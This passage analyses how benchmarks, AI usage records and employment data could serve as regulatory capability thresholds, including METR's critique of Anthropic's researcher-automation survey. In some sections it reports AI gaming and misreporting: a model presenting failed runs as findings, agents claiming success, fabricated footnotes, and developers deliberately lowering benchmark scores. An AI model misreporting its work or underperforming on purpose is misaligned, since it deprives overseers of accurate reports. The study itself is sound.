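A model's score also depends on how much work it does on each task. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points by prompting it to check its work and formatting. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than its predecessor on an outside version of GDPval. Elo ratings are calculated from comparisons between pairs of models, and a 45-point gap means that the older model would win about 56% of the time. But Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for its predecessor, so it may have been just as capable and stopped sooner. If scores can fall for that reason, a threshold without rules on elicitation could release a stronger model from obligations that applied to a weaker one.

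A model that already scores 85% on GDPval has little room to improve. Elo ratings solve this problem because they have no ceiling, but they have no connection to human performance. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866. A cut-off of 1900 would not show what share of a job a model can do. Including professionals' work in the same comparisons would restore the connection to human performance.

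Work samples can give earlier warning than labour-market evidence because a developer can run them before release. However, models would already have reached a threshold of parity with professionals on GDPval by April 2026. A regulator who wanted a warning now would need harder tasks or a stricter standard, such as a limit on serious errors.

Auditing is difficult while the developer controls the test. OpenAI wrote GDPval, recruited its graders, trained the automated one and decides which scores to publish. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists dozens of benchmark results but none for GDPval. Mercor doesn't develop models, but it sells training tasks written by the same network of experts as its benchmarks. It also describes the APEX-Agents dataset as entirely open in one place and says in another that the full set stays private to prevent training on it. Vidgen and colleagues had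 already published all 480 original tasks with their answers.

Developers can train on the published tasks to raise a model's score, but they could just as easily lower the score to avoid obligations. GPT-5's losses on GDPval came mainly from formatting errors, so a developer could make a model lose more comparisons by training it to produce messy slides, without making it less capable. Asking graders to judge content separately from appearance would help, but a developer could still lower the content grade by training the model to leave out one required figure.

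New, secret tasks would prevent memorisation, and a regulator could afford to have independent experts mark them. At the $86 per review that Patwardhan and colleagues estimate, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 per model. OpenAI has 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks, but a regulator could not rely on them because OpenAI can see them and is one of the developers that the threshold would bind.

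## The gap between passing tests and doing the job

In September 2025, graders rated the best AI model's documents at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of the comparisons in GDPval. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. The best models would have nearly reached a 50% capability threshold on GDPval but fallen far short of it on Remote Labor Index, although they were released only weeks apart.

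### Whole projects from a freelance market

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects. Most came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who sold the researchers work they had already done. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work, and the professional's finished deliverable. In one, an AI agent must make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five short animations from photographs. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

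The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work and a few others. Mazeika and colleagues considered using O*NET but found it less suited to freelance work. They excluded projects that involve physical labour, contact with other people or a long wait for results, and those that graders could not inspect in a web browser. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that the index leans towards design, video and other multimedia work because of this last rule. The index's scores therefore don't measure the share of all remote work that AI can do.

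Graders compare the AI system's deliverable with the professional's and choose one of three ratings. The lowest rating means a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work. The middle rating means the work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, and the highest means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the top two ratings. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed marking schemes but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

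Reported agreement between graders was above 94%, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so we can infer little from the figure about how graders would handle borderline work.

The automation rate also counts a $50 logo as much as a $10,000 animation. An agent that completed only the cheaper half of the projects would score 50% but earn at most 17% of the roughly $144,000 that the professionals' work cost. Mazeika and colleagues report dollars earned separately, and a threshold would have to specify which measure it uses.

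### From 2.5% to about 16%

The best score rose quickly, from six of the 240 projects at launch to 38 (15.8%) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in early July. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so the July figure probably understates what current models can do. Because the sample is only 240 projects, Fable 5's true rate could also be anywhere from about 12% to 21%.

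Part of the rise comes from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a graphics processor when they needed one. A second AI agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5, because it costs more to run, and $50 for the other two models.

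Human grading is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. It adjusted the judge on four earlier systems until its pass rate matched the human graders' 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed far more projects than people did, with 17.9% versus 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% versus 8.3% for Opus 4.8. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was misshapen and had no textures. A judge can catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, and AI systems are still poor at using it.

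The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, but a 15% cut-off applied to its scores would have imposed obligations on GPT-5.5, whose real score was less than half the cut-off.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

A freelance project comes with a complete brief, which many employees never get. Epoch AI therefore tested models on work its own staff do regularly. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

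The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. If a person had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

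In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further test of six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two are roughly level on Epoch's capability index, a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks. In October, by contrast, Fable 5.1 was behind GPT-6 Astra on the index but level with it on Epoch's work. A regulator who relied on the index alone would have missed a large difference in how useful the two November models were to Epoch.

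In research tasks, models failed in ways a supervisor might recognise from a weak junior colleague. They reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people, which suggests they would be unreliable at checking themselves. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre, so even within one organisation the result depends on whose work the models are compared with.

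This is a small test from one employer, whose staff chose the tasks, set the standard and marked the work. The tasks also change as AI improves. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then doesn't measure how much of a job AI can do. If a tester dropped each task as soon as AI mastered it, the score on the remaining tasks could stay at 65% until only one was left.

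### Developers who work with AI

In a 2025 randomised trial, METR measured how AI affects experienced developers in their normal work. Sixteen developers worked on a total of 246 tasks in open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

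That result is now out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that later models speed developers up materially. But METR now considers the trial's method unreliable, partly because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and not affect the rest. AI would save a quarter of the total time, but if the developer withheld those five tasks, the trial would find no saving.

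Many developers also now run several AI agents at once, which makes the time taken per task misleading. If three tasks each take two hours by hand and three hours with agents, a developer who runs all three at the same time finishes in three hours instead of six, even though each task took longer. A threshold based on this kind of trial would become less reliable as AI became more useful.

METR has also studied whether the people who maintain software projects would accept code written by AI. In the benchmark SWE-bench, a model tries to fix real problems in open-source software, and automated tests check the result. In a note from March 2026, METR concluded that maintainers would not merge many of the changes that pass. The tests check how the code behaves in the cases their writers thought of. Maintainers also care whether other people can understand the code and whether it will be easy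 to change later.

### Why good test results don't add up to a job

Task length doesn't seem to explain the gap, even though projects in the Remote Labor Index take much longer than the tasks in most other tests. When Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks in February 2026, the best score was 74% on GDPval, where tasks took people about seven hours, but only 30% on APEX-Agents, where they took about two, and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety also found that success within the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

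Missing context is a better explanation. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI in February 2026. One was writing an article on how well people had forecast AI progress. Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 the survey data and asked it to learn the style from earlier articles. The draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again. Some were data analysis errors, but Ho also blamed the model's lack of context about his preferences, which a colleague would have learned over months of working together. Brand and Burnham point out that all three benchmarks they reviewed leave out a company's policies, processes and strategy.

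Goals are often unclear as well. One client in the Remote Labor Index wanted a 60-second animated advertisement that would build trust in a tree-care company, and supplied only a recording of the voiceover. The agent has to decide what would make a homeowner trust the company, and that decision can't be checked against an answer key. Epoch's graphic design task had the same difficulty. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart crammed with information, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Adding AI critics may not solve this. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, used them in projects with Fable 5.2. They found errors and proposed fixes, but Mollick still had to judge whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull.

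These tests involve almost no coordination with other people. In all three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the system gets one prompt and delivers one result, and it can't ask the client questions. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If AI learned to write better questions, someone would still have to understand the guest's answers and think of good follow-ups during the conversation. The hard part of the job would then be something the test didn't cover.

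The economist Alex Imas and co-authors argue that competence at tasks and coordination within firms are separate thresholds. As EconoTimes summarises it, AI that gets better at writing, coding and mathematics may gradually change wages, prices and who does which work, while industries keep much the same structure. Better coordination among AI agents would affect how firms grow, and past a critical point it could abruptly change employment, wages and market concentration. If that is right, regulators could not foresee the abrupt changes from a steady rise in task scores, and would need a trigger based on direct measures of coordination.

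The argument is theoretical, but one new test is consistent with it. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes simulated nine-hour workdays in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. This wide spread suggests some models have acquired an ability the others mostly lack, though a simulated office may be easier to manage than a real one.

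AI has trouble with long chains of steps even when every step is simple. Another of Ho's tasks was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours of copying and formatting. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text to one site but then made up the footnotes and put them in the wrong format. Small chances of error compound over many steps, as they do when a job score is the product of its task scores. People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and go back to fix them. The trouble with long chains needn't conflict with the finding that longer projects are no harder for AI, because hours of human work are a poor measure of how many steps can ruin the result.

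Checking AI work can take up much of the time it saves, as it did with GDPval. Checking takes longer when the mistakes look like results. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusion would have believed it, and finding the error meant checking how GPT-6 Astra had set up the experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a whole research project, in which they had to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn that AI will claim to have succeeded anyway.

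Responsibility is the cause of this gap that tests capture least. While the browser agent was working on Ho's article, its cursor passed over the button that would have published it, with invented footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. The agent didn't publish it, but Ho was alarmed enough to step in. Publishing it would have counted as one failed task in a benchmark, but at work Epoch would have had to send out a correction and Ho would have had to explain it. Employers give important work to people who will answer for the outcome, so they may keep a person in charge even after AI makes fewer errors. A capability threshold should leave responsibility out, just as Morris and colleagues would leave out deployment, because a rule that a person must sign a contract doesn't change what the AI system can do.

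### Dangerous before it is employable

One objection to relying on this gap is that it is closing quickly. In February 2026, Ho thought there was at most a 10% chance that AI would complete any one of the three tasks on its first try by the end of the year, and expected the chance to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. By autumn, Epoch had already handed part of its chart-making to AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose roughly sevenfold in nine months, from 1:39 to about 1:5. If they rose by the same factor again, the automation rate would reach about 58% in spring 2027. This projection is crude because it uses only two points, and better test set-ups account for some of the rise. Still, a regulator who chose a 50% cut-off in October 2025 because 2.5% seemed far away might have had only about a year and a half to prepare.

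A more serious objection is that a system may be dangerous long before it can hold a job. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. It did this without human help, for about $1,000 per version. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best downloadable models are six to seven months behind the leading models on cybersecurity.

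Most of the causes of the gap offer little protection when an attacker uses a model to turn a security fix into an attack. The fix supplies much of the context, and the goal is clear because the attack either works or doesn't. Results are therefore easy to check, so the attacker can discard dozens of failed attempts and keep one that succeeds. The attacker also has no client to consult and no interest in taking responsibility. A model could therefore be a capable hacker even if it is a poor employee, and its score on freelance design projects wouldn't reveal the hacking ability.

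Whole-job tests are more relevant to harms that require an AI system to run a large operation by itself, such as a research programme with many people and experiments. Such operations depend on context, coordination and long chains of work, so a test of single documents would probably trigger obligations too early. Models had passed parity with professionals on GDPval by April 2026, yet in November none could do any of Epoch's tasks to the standard of its staff.

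Even for research, though, waiting until AI can replace an employee could mean acting too late. An output that meets 82% of the requirements fails Epoch's test, but a researcher who can fix the remaining 18% quickly may still finish much sooner. METR's developers went from being slowed down by AI to being sped up by it while still doing the job themselves. If the danger is that AI speeds up AI research, that change matters, but it would not set off a trigger based on replacing the researcher.

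## Records of AI use and employment

The tests described so far show how AI systems handle tasks that a tester chose. Records of use show which tasks people choose to give to AI, and employment data may show whether employers then need fewer workers. A capability threshold could be based on either. For example, an obligation might apply once AI was doing half the work of an occupation, or once hiring in that occupation had fallen by a fifth.

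### Matching conversations to tasks

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) uses two random samples from one week of November 2025. One has a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer service, and the other has a million exchanges from the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software.

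Claude assigns each anonymised transcript to an O*NET task and answers set questions about it, such as how long a professional would have needed and whether Claude succeeded. The researchers see only totals, not the conversations themselves, and the system drops groups with very few conversations or accounts. They compared Claude's answers with a person's on a small set of transcripts they were allowed to read because the users had sent feedback. They consider the answers directionally accurate but not exact.

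The system identifies the task but not the user's job, so a shop owner who uses Claude to repair a website adds to the count for programmers. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) linked survey responses from about 9,700 users to their usage and found that 23% were managers, though management tasks made up 4% of sessions.

### From tasks to a share of the job

The simplest measure counts a task as covered if it appears often enough in the data. By that measure, 49% of occupations have had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in earlier work. But the measure pools all the reports so far, so the figure can't fall, and it counts tasks as fully covered even if Claude often gets them wrong.

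Appel and colleagues therefore calculate "effective AI coverage", the percentage of a worker's day that Claude could perform successfully:

Effective AI coverage = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here sᵢ is Claude's success rate on task i, or zero if the task is missing from the data, and wᵢ is the task's share of the worker's time. Claude estimates how long each task takes, and the task's frequency comes from O*NET's surveys.

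Only two of data entry keyers' nine tasks appear in the data, so their task coverage is 22%. But one of the two, reading source documents and entering the data, takes up more of their time than any other task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fills 70% of the day and Claude succeeds at it 80% of the time, while the other covered task fills 5% of the day with 60% success. Effective coverage is then 0.56 + 0.03, or 59%. For microbiologists, effective coverage is lower than task coverage, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the most time-consuming one, hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

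The success rates are the weakest part of the calculation. Claude judges its own success from the transcript, which can't include a mistake that the user discovers the next day. The rates also cover only the tasks that users chose to give Claude. On Claude.ai, success falls slowly as tasks get longer and would reach 50% only at about 19 hours of human work, compared with 3.5 hours in the API data and two hours for a similar model on METR's software tests. Appel and colleagues suggest that Claude.ai users break long tasks into steps and correct Claude along the way, and that users on both services may avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail.

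This selection could keep a trigger based on success rates from firing when capability rises. Appel and colleagues point out that a better model might not show a higher success rate, because users may respond by giving it harder versions of the same tasks.

### Observed use against possible use

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, a 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combines Claude usage records with the 2023 exposure ratings. Their measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if the ratings class it as exposed and the records show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Tasks that people hand over entirely to Claude get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by working time. Computer programmers score highest, at 75%, and data entry keyers score 67%.

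The ratings suggest that AI could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is only 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory attribute such gaps partly to the limits of the models and partly to legal constraints, missing software and the need for people to check results. For example, they had not seen Claude authorise drug refills, a task the ratings class as fully exposed. But Doctronic's AI system had been renewing prescriptions in Utah since January, which Claude's records didn't show.

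Adoption also depends on income and on whether companies change how they work. Danes use Claude about twice as much as Denmark's share of the world's working-age population would predict, and across countries, use per person rises with income. A threshold based on national use could therefore apply in Denmark years before it applied in a poorer country with access to the same model. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

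In the June survey, users said AI could do a larger share of their work entirely on its own than observed exposure showed for their occupations. But the survey reached mostly frequent users, and not everyone in an occupation does all of its tasks.

Records of use can also overstate what AI can do alone. In November 2025, people worked with Claude in 52% of Claude.ai conversations, for example to learn something or improve a draft, and handed tasks over to it in 45%. Even when a conversation matches a task, the AI may not replace any of the work. Appel and colleagues give the example of a conversation matched to a teacher's task of giving a lecture, when the teacher may still spend just as long in front of the class.

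Counting only the tasks that people hand over doesn't solve the problem. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude a task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. A trigger set at 35% would have applied in August but not in November, though nothing suggests that Claude had become less capable. Appel and colleagues suspect that new product features encouraged people to collaborate more. Product design had a similar effect in the June report, where the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for agents, took one prompt.

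### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment data avoid some of these problems because they record what employers do, whichever company's AI those employers use. The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure ratings.

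Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others. The shortfall was 15% on data to July 2025. It comes mainly from reduced hiring, and there is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

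Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and rising interest rates. The falls in employment are also concentrated in occupations where the Economic Index shows people delegating tasks to AI, which fits an effect of AI better than the other explanations. But the gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT's release, particularly around the pandemic.

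In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) scored every O*NET task by how far it consists of producing a first version of something, as opposed to judging whether the result is right. White-collar occupations that mostly produce first versions have had slower employment growth in every period since 2012, with no break after 2022. Gan also describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply, often to nothing measurable, once they account for remote work. That conflicts with the finding of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the same occupations tend to be exposed to both.

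Comparing firms gives better evidence of AI's effect on employment. In a résumé study of about 65 million US workers, which Gan also summarises, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at firms that had advertised for people to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at these firms had fallen by about 9% relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no abrupt change. This isn't conclusive, because firms that adopt AI early may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but that total employment at firms reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

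Studies of unemployment have found much less. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, and found no clear rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs. Their method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. They also found a 14% drop in the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations, but it was barely statistically significant. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the same survey to study the summer of 2026. It found that unemployment among recent graduates had not jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

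These findings are compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university, which lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. A trigger based on the unemployment rate would miss that change.

### Productivity

If AI were doing a large share of the economy's work, output per hour should eventually rise. US labour productivity has grown by roughly 1.8% a year since 2019. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, Tamkin and McCrory (2025) calculated that the AI models of 2025 could double that rate over the next decade. They had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI, then weighted the savings by working time and wages. They assumed that the whole economy adopts AI, and they left out the time people spend checking Claude's work after the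 conversation.

Appel and colleagues repeated the calculation with their larger samples and reduced the savings according to Claude's success rates. The gain fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. It fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6, when they assumed that slow tasks hold back the rest of a job. These figures included only tasks with at least 200 conversations, a minimum they chose because it reproduced the earlier result. With a minimum of 15, the Claude.ai estimate would have been about five points before any of these reductions.

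A regulator could fix these choices in advance, but couldn't easily check the answer against official statistics, because investment, recessions and many other factors also affect measured productivity.

### Which obligations these records could trigger

The case for an employment trigger is strongest when the trigger is used to support workers. Anthropic (2026) proposes this in its economic policy framework, with the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger". At about 5% unemployment, the government would take preparatory steps such as wage insurance for people who move to lower-paid jobs. At about 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits and might regulate how fast firms displace workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds a level for unprecedented unemployment, at which a large share of the workforce might need a replacement income.

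The dispute over causes matters less for benefits, because a worker who loses a job needs income whether the reason is AI or a recession. The cause does affect how long support should last, and it would matter a great deal if AI developers had to pay for the support.

An unemployment trigger can still go off late. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that if everyone in the most exposed tenth of jobs were laid off, US unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%. On that estimate, a 10% trigger would go off only after about two-thirds of those workers had lost their jobs, if nobody else did. Anthropic's framework also recommends watching signals such as wages and labour force participation. Hiring of young workers could be another signal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month.

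However, a hiring trigger would be less reliable. Using data to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 15% with a simple comparison and 13% with their earlier method, which adjusted for changes at individual firms. In addition, about 30% of the workers in the ADP sample have no recorded job title, so the researchers fill in occupations from those workers' other records where they can.

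How far outsiders can check a trigger depends on who holds the data.

| Record | Who holds it | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with Claude | Anthropic | The questions put to Claude and the published totals, but not the transcripts |
| Payroll records | ADP | Indicators published with Stanford, but not the underlying records |
| Household survey | US government | Anonymised individual responses |

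National unemployment is also hard for a developer to manipulate. A developer can much more easily change its own usage figures, for instance by redesigning a product so that users approve each step, or by classifying conversations with a different model. Appel and colleagues changed their classifier between reports for ordinary reasons, and say such changes tend to have modest effects.

Usage records could still trigger reporting duties. If AI seemed to be taking over most of an occupation's tasks, a regulator could require developers to provide more detail about that occupation, and a false alarm would do little harm. Developers would first need a basic duty to report, because a regulator can't tell when usage has reached a threshold if the records are private. In its framework, Anthropic supports reporting requirements for AI companies, including itself, and acknowledges that one company's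 data is incomplete.

Neither kind of record can trigger checks before release, because an unreleased model has no customers and has displaced no workers outside the company that made it, though its developer may already be using it heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by the company's employees. The public knows this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. A model that did most of a developer's research could be absent from customer records, and even large changes in the developer's own hiring would be too small to show up in national employment data.

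## The AI researcher's job as a threshold

The AI researcher is the only occupation that leading AI companies have written into their capability thresholds. A system that could do this job might speed up AI development, and other dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons, could then arrive before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic wrote the most explicitly job-based version of this threshold, and there is a public record of how the company tested it.

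### From an entry-level researcher to a rate of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reaches the upper one if it can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is the growth in training computation multiplied by the gains in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress, at the average 2018–2024 rate, in one year, which it estimated to be a roughly 1,000-fold increase.

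The lower level required security good enough to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend and explaining how the company had reduced them. The upper level required another such case and, at minimum, security against theft by states.

Anthropic could rule out both levels without testing for the whole job if it showed that a model failed an easier test, a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had reached it. The easier test works well while models fail it, but once they pass, somebody has to assess the job itself.

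Outsiders cannot easily assess the job because only Anthropic knows what its entry-level researchers do. The job also changes over time. A junior researcher who spends the day directing AI agents does different work from one who wrote code by hand in 2024, so a model could improve a great deal and still be unable to automate the job because the job has changed too.

In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the entry-level job as a threshold and kept one based on the rate of AI progress, much like the old upper level. The threshold was now AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

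Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets two ways to meet the threshold. One is still based on a job, but a much bigger one, since the models would have to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a doubling of the rate of progress, relative to both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

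In the policy's example, developers in a normal year triple both their training computation and their efficiency, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computation still only tripled, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, as much as it does in three normal years.

Anthropic also changed its obligations at this threshold. It now plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its own AI development, and regular checks of how its models behave. It lists stricter measures for the whole industry, including protection against the best-resourced states, but does not promise to follow them alone. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. It makes further commitments if other developers are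 also taking strong safety measures, and would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases. Regardless of what other developers do, if a model crosses the threshold and the public risk report omits what a reader would need to judge the danger, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also combined jobs with rates of progress.

| Framework | Job-based wording | Rate-based wording |
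|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Automates an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replaces all research scientists and engineers | Twice the expected rate and twice the fastest earlier rate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
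| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Automates any Google team working on improving AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast |

OpenAI's "High" level is unusual because it measures how much a model helps researchers instead of whether it can replace them, so a model could reach it while every researcher still had a job. It also compares researchers with their own output in 2024, which keeps the baseline from shifting as they adopt AI. But it is hard to estimate how much a good human assistant adds to a researcher's output, let alone whether a model adds the same amount.

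### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the entry-level threshold. The company's models had by then saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to rule anything out. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

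The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. Eleven of the 16 participants initially chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

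That was not quite accurate, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no. In its updated review, METR assumes Anthropic will correct this in the public report.

The scale was a worse problem. Sixteen people who each thought there was a 40% chance would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen people who each thought there was a 1% chance. That difference matters if the aim is to show that a catastrophe is very unlikely. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

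METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its own trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR was especially sceptical of people's guesses about what a model they had barely used could do if given better tools.

METR considered several other problems minor. The survey's title, "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", named the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the heading of the table with the crucial question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards low answers. Following up only with those whose answers implied higher risk could have done the same, since it could correct errors in only one direction, like the second reviews in Utah's prescription pilot. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

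METR's most important criticism would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI did all the coding, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, AI progress could speed up enormously. The job-based threshold would not be crossed, because no researcher's whole job would have been automated. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, such as biology, and METR wanted an argument for this.

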